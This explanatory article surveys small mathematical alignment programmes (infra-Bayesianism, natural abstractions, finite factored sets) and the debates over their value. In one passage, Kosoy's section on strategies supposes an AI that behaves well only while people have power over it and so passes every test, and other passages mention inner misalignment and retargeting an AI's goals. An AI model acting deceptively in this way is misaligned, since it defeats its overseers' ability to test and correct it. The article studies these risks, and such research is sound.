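# Small mathematical research programmes in AI alignment that continued after the field turned to experiments

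## What these programmes are and what the rest of the field turned to

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. In 2026 most alignment researchers run experiments on trained neural networks, mainly language models. A few work instead on a mathematical theory of how agents learn, decide, form concepts and exist inside the world they act on. This work is usually called agent foundations.

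Three such programmes continued after the rest of the field turned to experiments. Vanessa Kosoy, who has a mathematics degree and long experience in software, runs the learning-theoretic agenda, which aims to derive guarantees about alignment from a theory of learning agents. She and Alex Appel developed its best-known part, infra-Bayesianism. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, and his collaborator David Lorell look for concepts that very different minds would share. Scott Garrabrant, a longtime researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), devised two formal languages for describing agents and time, Cartesian frames and finite factored sets.

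In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy informally defined an agent as a system that has goals, learns elaborate models of the world it is embedded in, and uses them to plan far ahead. Humans fit this definition, and aliens would too. Most of the mathematical difficulty comes from the agent being part of the world it models.

### An agent inside the world it models

Textbook reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, treats the agent as separate from its environment. The agent acts on the environment and receives observations and rewards, but nothing in the environment can directly alter the agent's internal workings. This is accurate enough for a chess program, because the computation that chooses its moves is not part of the game.

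A program that controls the cooling of an office building might run on a computer in the basement. To set the fans, it has to predict the temperature at noon. Its own calculations heat the basement, so the forecast depends on how long it will keep calculating, which depends in part on the forecast. It also can't hold a perfect model of the building, because the building includes the computer's own memory, and no finite memory has room for an exact copy of itself plus everything else. The program may even control a switch that cuts the power to its own computer. Garrabrant and Abram Demski, then colleagues at MIRI, wrote about problems of this kind in 2018 under the name embedded agency.

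Kosoy told Petillo that her agenda starts from classical reinforcement learning theory and from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, and then looks for what they lack. AIXI's hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could simulate. No program can compute AIXI itself, however powerful the computer, so those hypotheses don't include a world that contains an AIXI.

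Other agents cause the same problem. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe two players of a known game, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in H may itself lie outside H. If Bob adopts such a strategy, Alice faces an opponent she has ruled out in advance. This violates the assumption that learning theorists call realizability, which is that the true environment is among the hypotheses a learner considers. Kosoy and Pathak write that realizability works only when the agent is more expressive than its environment. An environment that contains equally capable agents does not meet that condition.

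### What each programme tries to answer

Kosoy and Appel study how an agent can learn in a world too large for any of its hypotheses to describe fully. Any model of the world that fits in a computer's memory is a simplification, but the standard guarantees for learners assume that one of the hypotheses is exactly right. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy presented infra-Bayesianism as a framework for this problem in reinforcement learning, with hypotheses that can leave parts of the world unspecified. The first post in the infra-Bayesianism series appeared on 26 August 2020, according to LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page. The research agenda around it goes back to 2018.

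Wentworth is interested in which simplifications a mind will choose. The cooling program cannot store the position of every air molecule, but one number per room, the temperature, is enough for its job. A caretaker with a thermometer and a program trained on fan speeds have different data and different machinery. If both still arrive at something like temperature, the concept depends more on the building than on either of them. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many minds, human and artificial, converge on similar high-level concepts in this way. Wentworth made testing it a research project in 2021.

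This offers alignment a route to translating between a user's concepts and an AI system's. A user who asks the system to keep people comfortable needs it to have a concept of comfort that matches the user's own. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate could attach their words to these shared quantities, though the agents would still have to work out which word goes with which quantity. The same problem arises between an old scientific theory and its replacement.

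Garrabrant's concern is the boundary between agent and world. Treating "the program" and "the building" as two things was already a choice, because the computer belongs to both. In *Finite Factored Sets*, the slides of a talk, he lists among his aims a theory of agents embedded in the environment they are optimizing. A Cartesian frame is a table that gives the world resulting from each combination of an agent's option and an environment's state, and the same set of worlds allows many such tables. Finite factored sets assume less. They start with only a set of possible worlds, without a list of variables, and recover from it what comes before what.

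### The empirical turn

Around 2017, mathematics of this kind was near the centre of a small field. A MIRI newsletter from about that time opens with new posts on the foundations of decision theory and on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. Experiments had also started. MIRI's July newsletter (2017) links to a joint DeepMind and OpenAI project on learning from human preferences, in which people compared pairs of short video clips of a program's behaviour and the program learned to do more of what they preferred. The test cases were Atari games and simulated robots.

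Language models gave alignment researchers much richer systems to experiment on. These models could follow instructions in ordinary language, but they could also mislead people. Because companies were releasing them to the public, their faults needed immediate attention. Learning from human preferences became a standard step in training chatbots. In 2026 a typical alignment project trains a model in a particular way and tests how it behaves, or examines how it works internally. Researchers use probes to read information from a network's internal activity, and steering to change that activity and thereby the model's behaviour.

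Theoretical work continued. The *Theory* page of Shallow Review, a catalogue of AI safety research, has separate entries for natural abstractions (ten papers), the learning-theoretic agenda (six) and agent foundations (ten). Kosoy uses "agent foundations" for the whole area, including her own agenda. Her broader usage is more helpful because the programmes share the problem of the embedded agent.

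### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI had been the main home of this mathematics, though for a shorter time than its reputation suggests. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to hasten the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, believing that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later concluded that this was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. According to MIRI's strategy update for 2024, agent foundations became a main focus in 2013. In 2017 a new, engineering-heavy set of alignment projects took over as the primary focus.

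The 2017 research push did not last either. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. MIRI continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale, with a team it did not try to enlarge.

MIRI turned to politics in 2023. In an update, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that the institute was aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. He explained that hope of anyone finding a technical solution in time had declined, and that the public and policymakers had been more receptive to warnings than MIRI expected. Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, dissented in a footnote, saying she thought research was its greater comparative advantage over the medium to long term. Stewart (2024) wrote in *April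 2024 Newsletter* that MIRI's "new top priority is broad public communication and policy change", and that it would continue to support various technical research programmes.

The agent foundations team lost that support within months. MIRI announced that Garrabrant and his colleagues would leave at the end of June 2024 and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had grown more pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. MIRI's leadership considered giving the team a different focus or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's financial umbrella, but decided against both. The announcement called some of the team's work "stellar", so the stated objection was to the timetable rather than the quality of the mathematics.

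MIRI has kept to its new course. The objective of its 2024 communications strategy is to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduces a news channel that runs seven days a week, and reports an opinion piece in *The Hill* that urges the US government to lead a global halt. In September 2026, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked a year since the publication of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a piece of the same name, and gave away 1,000 copies of the book. MIRI still publishes research papers, but those it listed in June 2026 are about the technical side of AI governance.

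Kosoy had also received money from MIRI. She told Petillo that she took no part in the pivot and that she expected dangerous AI to arrive later than many others did. According to her author page, she is now research lead at CORAL (the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory), director of AI research at the organisation ALTER, and a doctoral student at the Technion in Haifa, where her thesis research and her alignment research are the same work.

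### Four shared concepts

The theories differ a good deal in their mathematics, but they draw on a small common stock.

A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a number from 0 to 1, and the numbers add up to 1. For a fair die, each face gets 1/6.

A prior is the distribution that a learner holds over its hypotheses before it sees any data, and Bayesian updating is the rule for revising it. Write P(H | E) for the probability of hypothesis H given evidence E. The rule is

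P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, with a prior of 1/2 for each, and the first toss lands heads. The two-headed coin gave that result probability 1 and the fair coin gave it 1/2, so P(E) is 3/4, and the probability of the two-headed coin rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The same learner shows how realizability can fail. Now suppose a machine makes the coin alternate between heads and tails. The first tail rules out the two-headed coin, so the learner becomes certain that the coin is fair and from then on gives even odds on every toss, even though the tosses are easy to predict.

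Two quantities X and Y are conditionally independent given a third, Z, if someone who knows Z learns nothing more about Y from X. In symbols, P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) × P(Y | Z). The readings of two thermometers in a room rise and fall together, but someone who knows the true temperature can't use one thermometer's small error to predict the other's. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems depend on conditional independence.

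A partition of a set divides it into non-empty parts so that each element lies in exactly one part. Garrabrant's example is the set of two-digit strings 00, 01, 10 and 11. The question "What is the first bit?" divides them into {00, 01} and {10, 11}, and "Do the bits match?" divides them into {00, 11} and {01, 10}. If the elements are possible worlds, a partition corresponds to a question about which world is actual, and its parts are the possible answers.

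### Publications from 2018 to 2026

Much of the early work appeared as long posts on LessWrong, a web forum whose *Finite Factored Sets* page still indexes Garrabrant's posts. Work on Kosoy's programme has since moved towards academic papers. Kosoy developed part of infra-Bayesianism in her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), and she and Appel followed it with *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. In 2026 she published a series on predicting sequences, *Stringological sequence prediction I*, *II* and *III*. Aryal and colleagues (2026) presented *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* at a workshop of a reinforcement learning conference.

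| Date | Publication | Programme |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | Kosoy's first statement of the learning-theoretic agenda | Learning-theoretic agenda |
| October 2018 | Garrabrant and Demski's series on embedded agency | Agent foundations in general |
| August 2020 | Introduction to the infra-Bayesianism series (LessWrong) | Learning-theoretic agenda |
| October 2020 | Garrabrant's series on Cartesian frames | Cartesian frames |
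| April 2021 | Wentworth's project to test the natural abstraction hypothesis | Natural abstractions |
| May 2021 | Garrabrant's first post on finite factored sets (LessWrong) | Finite factored sets |
| November 2021 | Infra-Bayesian physicalism (Kosoy) | Learning-theoretic agenda |
| November 2022 | Garrabrant's "Counterfactability" (LessWrong) | Finite factored sets |
| April 2023 | Status report on the agenda (Kosoy) | Learning-theoretic agenda |
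| May 2024 | Thesis on imprecise bandits (Kosoy) | Learning-theoretic agenda |
| April 2025 | *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* | Learning-theoretic agenda |
| June 2025 | "Ambiguous Online Learning" (Kosoy) | Learning-theoretic agenda |
| September 2025 | *Natural Latents* | Natural abstractions |
| March 2026 | *Stringological sequence prediction I* | Learning-theoretic agenda |
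| May 2026 | Infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agents (Aryal and colleagues) | Learning-theoretic agenda |
| July 2026 | *Stringological sequence prediction II* | Learning-theoretic agenda |
| September 2026 | *Stringological sequence prediction III* | Learning-theoretic agenda |
| October 2026 | Computational tractability of robust bandits (Kosoy and Pathak) | Learning-theoretic agenda |

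## Why their proponents carry on

Wentworth and Kosoy have both explained at length why they stay with theory, Wentworth in year-end posts beginning with *The Plan* in 2021, and Kosoy in essays and her interview with Petillo. They give several arguments, some of which could be wrong even if others are right.

### Many plans, one obstacle

Wentworth explains his reasoning most fully in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023). He argues that researchers should clear up their confusion about agents and abstraction until interpretability, the work of reading a neural network's internal states, becomes reliable. They would then look through an AI system's concepts for a good goal and redirect the system towards it.

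Wentworth doesn't expect events to follow this route exactly, so he looks for subproblems that block many routes at once, which he calls robust bottlenecks. He compares himself to someone trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940. Whatever the final design, that person would have benefited from making quick prototypes out of odd materials and from ways to see the electric fields and charges inside them.

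The argument runs as follows:

- Plans for alignment that otherwise differ greatly get stuck at the same point, because nobody has a theory of which concepts a mind will form and how they correspond to things in the world.
- An obstacle on many of the routes people have thought of probably also lies on routes they haven't thought of, including the one that history takes.
- So work on a theory of abstraction is likely to pay off even if Wentworth's own plan is wrong.

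One of Wentworth's examples is interpretability. A technique called ROME looks for a simple component of a network's weights that seems to encode a particular fact or relation, and edits it. Wentworth says these edits aren't robust because the components mix several concepts. In his view, the problem is that researchers pick neurons, components of the weights, or directions in activation space because these are easy to measure, and then assume that the network's concepts come in that form.

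He compares this to dividing up an office badly. One team collects rocks, another tests widgets, and they consult each other only about office space. A widget tester proposes removing all the rocks and installing a machine that shakes the whole building. Neither idea affects the space budget, so the manager agrees to both. The right way to divide the work depends on the work itself, so someone has to study the work to find it.

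Wentworth meets the same obstacle in embedded agency. Suppose a researcher wants a program that takes a physics simulation and reports whether anything in it copies itself, as a bacterium does. No copy matches its original atom for atom, so the hardest part is defining "a copy of the same thing". Preferences raise a similar problem. Someone who plants a tree wants the tree itself to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. But "the tree" is a variable in that person's model of the world, and Wentworth knows of no general way to get from the variable to the actual plant.

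These examples make it plausible that several plans share an obstacle, but not that most do. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth mentions half a dozen common ideas for which abstraction doesn't seem to be the bottleneck, and dismisses them all as doomed. The ideas he had rejected in 2023 included training a model on human feedback and fixing problems as they appear, which he gave roughly a 10% chance of working. He argues that human raters make systematic errors, which a model can learn too. Repeated testing also doesn't fix faults that nobody notices. So the bottleneck argument will mainly persuade people who already expect feedback and repeated testing to fail.

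It also matters whether a theory of concepts is possible. Wentworth's favourite evidence that intuitive ideas can have exact definitions comes from information theory. Engineers who fear that a device leaks secrets by radio might ensure that the radio signal has zero correlation with the device's internal signals, but a clever adversary could still extract information from more complicated statistical patterns. If the engineers instead ensure zero mutual information, the radio signal is statistically independent of the internal signals, and no analysis of it will reveal anything about them.

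A definition can be approximate and still be safe to optimize, provided that the approximation holds everywhere. Suppose that people really want to maximize U, and that the stated objective V never differs from U by more than ε. A system picks the option x with the highest V. For any other option y,

U(x) ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε.

The system's choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one available. The danger is an objective that matches U in familiar cases but differs from it elsewhere. In a well-known story, Soviet planners judged a factory by the number of nails it made, so the factory made many useless thumbtacks.

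Mutual information gives one intuitive idea a robust definition, but "concept" may not have one. A commenter on the 2025 update compared the search for a formula for good concepts to a search for the formula for a strong economy, which depends on many separate ideas. Another commenter thought Wentworth was generalizing from too few examples and treating particular objects, such as one rigid body, like categories, such as trees. If these critics are right, "understanding abstraction" covers many separate problems, and solving one of them would allow much less progress than Wentworth hopes.

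### Retargeting the search

Wentworth described the last step of his plan in an earlier post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He assumes that the AI system has concepts similar to ours and contains a general-purpose search process, which takes in a goal and looks for ways to reach it. Researchers would "just retarget the search" by finding the search process and the internal concept that corresponds to the goal they want, then writing that concept into the place where the search takes its goal.

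This would eliminate inner misalignment, in which a system learns to pursue something other than the objective it was trained on. People would still have to choose the right goal. Wentworth guessed that "what the user intends" would be easier to express in a system's own concepts than "human values". He also wrote that the method didn't seem robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target would be fatal.

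Wentworth and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued about this in the comments under the post, in a thread that *Highlights* later discussed. Shah doubted that the systems that matter would contain such a search, because a model that can perform 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, but then most of its skill would lie in the process that proposed them. He added that efficient search methods rely on rules of thumb, which often suit only one goal.

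Wentworth answered that a system can generate rules of thumb automatically by relaxing a problem, which means dropping some of its constraints. Someone solving a maze, for example, can ignore the walls and use straight-line distance as a guide, wherever the start and exit are. Another commenter offered a chess program as a counterexample. If its goal changed to having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, its methods for judging who is winning and its tables of solved endgames would be of little use.

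Shah then asked whether anyone could retarget an adult human, given full knowledge of the brain and the ability to edit it. He expected the answer to be no. Wentworth expected "basically yes", although the result would be very unlike a normal person. He argued that people already take on almost arbitrary tasks. In one job, for example, an acquaintance of his had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas. Shah accepted that a learned system could work this way, with a search that calls itself on subproblems and takes its overall goal from outside, but he still expected real systems to be more specialized.

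A commenter on the 2025 update made a stronger version of the objection, arguing that values are spread messily through a whole mind, in habits, drives, principles and relationships with other people, so there is no single place to rewrite them. Giving a mind precise new values would be about as hard as writing a new mind. The commenter asked readers to imagine editing a person to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproven at the time, print the proof on every planet in the galaxy and finally destroy all intelligent life. This goal is simpler than human values, but no small edit seems likely to produce it. After a century of research, neuroscientists might make someone work on a mathematical problem for ten minutes, but then the person's old values would return.

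Another commenter defended retargeting by arguing that people can work out what they would do if they had quite different goals, and that these plans are not much worse than their usual ones. So over short periods, the ability to plan is largely separate from the goals it serves. An edit might start this kind of reasoning and keep it going.

The critic replied by imagining a mathematician alone on a well-stocked island for 50 years, and asked whether one edit at the start could keep the mathematician working on a chosen problem for much of that time. The mathematician would eventually wonder why the problem was worth working on, and removing the ability to ask such questions would also damage the ability to choose useful approaches. After some hours of thought, the critic became a little more hopeful about well-defined research problems, but not about human values.

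The defence is convincing for tasks but much less so for the lasting values that Wentworth's plan requires. But his case for studying abstraction doesn't depend on this step. Even if trained systems turn out to have no general-purpose search, he expects a theory of concepts to remove the main obstacle to powerful interpretability. Researchers could then see what a system was aiming at, but would need some other way to change that aim.

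### Theory before engineering

Wentworth also argues from how engineers work. Bridge engineers test materials separately and use mechanics to predict how the parts will behave together, so new designs often work the first time and engineers seldom have to build one bridge after another. Electrical engineers can rely on Maxwell's equations in a similar way, and chemical engineers on the periodic table. Without such a foundation, people tend to measure something other than what they think they are measuring, and repeated attempts don't bring them closer to what they want. The theory of agents consists mainly of Bayesian probability and expected utility, and Wentworth thinks it has many gaps. He concludes that alignment researchers should fill them before relying on trial and error.

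An engineer in 1600 who wanted a mile-high tower as soon as possible would have done better to improve materials and the understanding of loads, and put up the tower near the end, than to build taller and taller towers. *The Plan* similarly says that improving the range of gliders will never get anyone to the Moon.

Both examples are imaginary, and the actual history is less favourable. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun answers a colleague who had compared machine learning to alchemy. He lists inventions that came before the theory of how they worked, among them the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane. He argues that theorists naturally study simple phenomena and turn to complicated ones only when these have become important in practice. He also blames the demand for theory for researchers' mistake of abandoning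 neural networks for over ten years. Nothing guaranteed that training the networks would succeed, so researchers favoured methods they could prove things about.

The history of the steam engine offers some support to both sides. According to the University of Houston's *Mysterious Heat*, thermodynamics was "largely driven into being by the steam engine". But Crawford (2018) found that almost every major innovator in steam had help from a scientist. Robert Hooke advised Thomas Newcomen in 1703 to drive the piston purely by vacuum. James Watt was surprised to find that steam could heat about six times its own weight of water to boiling, and Joseph Black explained this with the theory of latent heat. Watt used the theory to work out that the cylinder should stay hot while the steam condensed elsewhere, which led to his separate condenser. These inventors made progress with only part of the theory.

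Deep learning is harder to reconcile with Wentworth's argument. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that basically all progress in deep learning has been empirical, often through crude tricks, and that alignment will probably come about in the same way. *Quick Paper Review* identifies theory's main practical contribution as new rules of thumb for adjusting training settings as models and datasets grow. These rules save effort, but neural networks were already working well without them.

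Wentworth argues that early AI researchers failed because they wrote categories of their own choosing into programs instead of discovering natural ones. In his view, brute-force training succeeded because it let networks discover natural categories, but it left these hidden from people. He also grants that engineering can lead to theory, as when failed attempts to build amplifiers led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors. He concedes that software is an exception to his rule about getting new designs right the first time, and that AI looks like software "but even more so".

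That concession weakens the comparison with bridges. The rest of the argument is about measurement. Newcomen could see whether his engine pumped water, and a deep learning researcher can see whether a network labels pictures correctly, but a researcher who tests an AI system for good intentions may see only good behaviour. The Wright brothers' work also suggests that there are alternatives to dangerous trials besides theory. They distrusted the published tables of aerodynamic data, so they learned from kites, gliders and their own wind tunnel before putting a motor in an aeroplane. Wentworth accepts experiments on a safer substitute as legitimate. Alignment researchers would still need to know which features of a small model carry over to a powerful one.

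### Confidence before full-scale tests

Kosoy's case centres on this question of what carries over. She told Petillo that nobody can reliably extrapolate from experiments without a theory behind them. A trend can look smooth and then break, or developers can switch to algorithms that behave differently. With most technologies, people would notice the failure and correct it, but a sufficiently powerful AI system could cause a failure that leaves nobody to do so. Algorithms are mathematical objects, so researchers can study them before anyone builds a dangerous one. Kosoy therefore wants a theory good enough to justify high confidence in an alignment method before anyone tries it at full scale.

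Kosoy calls her approach the conservative strategy. It begins by stopping as much other work on AI capabilities as possible. Theorists then develop the mathematics, ideally leaving the results most useful for building powerful AI until last. Experimenters design tests that would do little harm even if the theory were wrong. If a test goes badly, the theorists resume work, and if it goes well, the experimenters run a slightly more ambitious one. This continues until developers can deploy an AI system that protects the world against dangerous ones. Kosoy has compared this strategy with three others.

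| Strategy | What people would do | What worries Kosoy |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Develop the theory, then run tests of rising ambition | Someone else builds dangerous AI first |
| Incrementalist | Find a new capability, align the system that has it, check the result and repeat | Discoveries leak, alignment is hard to measure, and capabilities may jump |
| Butlerian | Postpone transformative AI indefinitely | Preventing it without help from such AI is extremely difficult, and success means giving up its benefits |
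| Transhumanist | Stop AI work, raise human intelligence and leave the problem to the augmented people | Augmenting adults looks harder than alignment and could change their values unnoticed |

The leading AI companies say they follow something like the incrementalist strategy. Kosoy objects most sharply to the step in which they check the result. A system might go along with people's wishes only while they have power over it, so it would pass every test until it no longer needed to. She thinks the companies in practice ask whether a system behaves well enough to sell.

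She says the main risk to the conservative strategy is that research nobody managed to stop will produce unaligned AI before the defence system is ready, and that the theory has a long way to go. She believes a competent civilization would follow this path, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove it is the best one for people in the actual world, where others carry on regardless.

Her claim that mathematics can go so far ahead of experiment is also open to doubt. She told Petillo that known physics and other science may well be enough to answer all the questions by mathematics alone. Yet she also described how poorly theorists understand deep learning. They have proved that training can fail on arbitrary data even when a network could represent the data perfectly. Training succeeds on real data because the world has some general property that makes it learnable, but nobody has managed to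 state that property. Theorists could not explain this success even with the algorithms, the physics and plenty of experimental results.

Kosoy sees three ways her theory could become useful. Theorists might combine it with a future theory of deep learning, or use it to design new kinds of AI that they understand from the start. Failing that, they might prove things about simplified algorithms and argue that real systems resemble them. This last option is the easiest, but it would not provide the high confidence that is the reason for putting theory first.

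### Checking a theory on ordinary objects

Theorists who don't experiment on large models need some other way to find out that they are wrong. Wentworth's answer is that ordinary physical systems can serve as tests, because they are plentiful and well understood. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, the structure of the world determines which concepts are useful, so researchers can study the world directly.

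His standard example is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their speeds, so an observer's detailed knowledge soon becomes useless for prediction. Only quantities that stay constant, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume, still help. *The Plan − 2025 Update* stresses that this applies equally to a human, an alien and a superintelligence. No real observer could measure the starting conditions precisely enough to avoid the problem.

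Day to day, Wentworth and Lorell talk through harder cases. They imagine simulating one rigid object as connected particles, as grid cells that light up where the object is, or as a mesh whose points keep changing. A good theory should identify the same object each time. When an idea works in these cases, they program a small test, for instance in a model of a magnet or in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The programming takes days, and they spend most of their time thinking.

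A definition would be wrong if it picked out something other than energy, volume and number of molecules for the gas, or gave unrelated answers for the same rigid object. These tests are useful for finding mistakes, but passing them is weaker evidence, because everyone knows the right answer beforehand and the theorists can adjust the definition until it fits. Most of what people care about is also unlike a gas. A commenter on the update pointed out that nobody has an intuitive explanation of why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C. Textbooks contain neat diagrams of things people can explain neatly, which may make the world look more orderly than it is.

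A harder test would be to use the theory to find something nobody already knows. Wentworth and Lorell tried this in late 2023 and early 2024, when they spent three to four months on an image editor that was meant to use their mathematics to find natural things to change inside an image-generating network. It didn't work very well. Wentworth later considered the project a major mistake, mainly because they learned so little from its failure. They had chosen the quickest and crudest method at every step, so they could tell almost nothing about whether the theory was at fault.

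The claim about minds needs its own test. Researchers could train several different networks on the same physical data and compare the quantities they use. If the networks predicted equally well using quantities that no one could translate into each other, this would be evidence against the hypothesis. But a defender could always reply, as Wentworth does about existing interpretability work, that the researchers had looked at the wrong parts of the networks. The test would be decisive only if the theory specified in advance which parts to compare.

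### Few people on the problem

Kosoy told Petillo that experiments and theory should go together, but that theory has fallen behind in alignment, so additional effort should go to theory. She thinks the main shortage is of theorists. Wentworth reaches a similar conclusion because he thinks ordinary trial and error will solve the problems it can whether or not any one person joins in, so an extra researcher makes the most difference on the problems it can't solve. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he compares the field to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

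The programmes are small. Kosoy posted a funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, on the website Manifund to hire a third researcher for her group, CORAL, but it raised no money.

But having few people on a problem is only part of the argument. Write p(n) for the chance that n researchers produce a useful theory in time, and V for the value of having it. One more researcher adds

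V × (p(n + 1) − p(n)).

If five theorists have a 1% chance of success and a sixth would raise it to 1.2%, the sixth adds 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be more than the thousandth person adds to a crowded field. But if the theory needs a century of work by a large department and there are only ten years, five or six theorists have almost no chance, and the sixth adds almost nothing, however neglected the subject. The argument therefore depends on the chance of success being large enough and rising noticeably with each new person. Incomplete results help if they are useful on their own, as Wentworth expects them to be for interpretability.

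Neglect can be a sign that informed people have looked at a problem and judged it hopeless, and MIRI spent years on this mathematics before withdrawing its support. But a commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* says that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of this kind was doomed. If so, the small number of researchers reflects one institution's pessimism more than a separate judgement of each programme. That would remove a reason to think success is unlikely, but it wouldn't be evidence that success is likely. In 2021 Wentworth gave his plan better than even odds of working in time. At the end of 2024 he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%, and said that he and Lorell would need to be three or four times as productive to feel roughly on track.

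### What would make them stop

Wentworth wrote in 2021, and again in 2023, that he would change strategy substantially only if dangerous AI were about 18 to 24 months away. He would still rely on the theory then, using the best understanding available to put together something practical. He thought this would take less than a year, leaving the rest as a margin for delays. The 2025 update says that he and Lorell mostly intend to stay with foundations "until very late in the game". AI systems could take over some of the research, but he expects people's own understanding to limit how well they can tell real progress from plausible nonsense.

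He also made a forecast that could have given him a reason to stop. In *The Plan*, he expected that within about five years alignment researchers would know which questions to ask and have the tools to answer them, or that he would at least have a workable approach of his own. By December 2024 he regarded the hope for the field as "basically dead", so he planned to do more of the work himself. A year later he described natural latents as a major foothold and the search for the next one as wide open.

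Kosoy has given no such deadline. She told Petillo that a foundational theory is the key "practically in any world", and that if governments delay dangerous AI, theory is the best use of the extra time. She did say that the theory itself might show that advanced AI is not dangerous, which would remove the need for her work on alignment.

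## Infra-Bayesianism: learning when no hypothesis is exactly true

Kosoy wants guarantees about agents that learn, and the usual guarantees for Bayesian learners depend on realizability, the assumption that the learner's prior gives the true environment some weight above zero. If that weight is w, the learner's probability for any sequence of observations is at least w times the sequence's true probability. Under logarithmic scoring, which penalizes a forecaster more for outcomes it thought less likely, the learner's total loss therefore exceeds that of someone who knew the truth by at most log(1/w), however long the sequence. For w = 1/1,000 this is about 10 bits. If w is zero, the excess loss has no limit, and Bayes' rule keeps w at zero whatever the evidence.

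A learner with no true hypothesis may predict reasonably well on some sequences and badly on others. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), Brittany Gelb described a learner that models its data as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. After h heads in n tosses, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). For the alternating coin of the earlier example, this probability settles at 1/2, the best fixed bias for that sequence. Suppose instead that the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After 31 tosses, 21 of them heads, the learner gives heads a probability of 2/3, but the next 32 tosses are all tails. It then gives heads a probability of about 0.34, and the next 64 tosses are all heads. Its predictions never settle, and they stay wrong for longer with each run.

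A learner can only use hypotheses that it has enough computing power to run, so none of them is likely to describe the real world exactly. Kosoy told Filan that "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

A commenter on Gelb's post objected that a learner can sometimes identify the true hypothesis without being able to compute it. Suppose a hidden function takes a network and returns either the size of its largest group of mutually connected points or the size of its largest group with no connections between its points. Nobody knows an efficient way to compute either for large networks. But a learner can tell which function it is by submitting a network in which every point connects to every other, because the first function would return the number of points and the second would return 1. Someone replied that the example was valid but that such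 cases were contrived. It seems very unlikely that anyone could write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and contains an exact description of the universe.

Predictors cause a different problem. In Gelb's example, a powerful predictor, Omega, has two unrelated yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Omega asks Bob, a Bayesian, one of them. Bob can decline or bet on an answer, gaining $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. He assumes that his bets affect neither the true answers nor Omega's choice of question. Whichever question Omega asks, he must give one answer a probability of at least 1/2, so betting on that answer seems to be worth at least 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05.

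But Omega can predict both the true answers and Bob's answers. Bob would get both questions right only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, Omega asks him one that he gets wrong. His true expected payoff is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1, a loss of about 48 cents a round. To predict this loss, he would need a hypothesis in which Omega's choice depends on his answers. That would mean modelling Omega, who may be far more complex than he is.

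### Credal sets and the worst case

The simplest kind of infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a credal set, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and closed means that it contains its own limits. Neither requirement affects decisions, because a mixture can't do worse than its worst ingredient. Given a credal set K, the agent chooses the action a that maximizes

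min over μ in K of E_μ[r(a)],

where r(a) is the reward and E_μ is the expected value under the distribution μ. This is the maximin rule.

A credal set can be true without being complete. The program that cools an office building could use the hypothesis that a room at 22°C with the fan on will be at 21°C or 22°C an hour later, with any split of probability between them. This leaves out the air molecules, the weather and the program's own computer, but it is exactly true if the temperature an hour later is always one of those two. Gelb's series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers models of this type, which merge many detailed states into a few coarse ones and still provide guarantees for the detailed system.

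So the theory weakens realizability but does not remove it. One of the agent's hypotheses must still be a true constraint on the world, though it no longer has to describe the world completely. Whether this is enough depends on how detailed a constraint must be to be useful. A hypothesis that allowed any temperature would certainly be true, but the program could not use it to decide when to run the fan.

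An urn of 90 balls illustrates the maximin rule. Thirty balls are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Let q be the probability of drawing a black ball, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Each winning bet pays $100.

| Winning colours | Probability of winning | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | $33.33 |
| Black | q | $0 |
| Yellow | 2/3 − q | $0 |
| Red or black | 1/3 + q | $33.33 |
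| Red or yellow | 1 − q | $33.33 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $66.67 |

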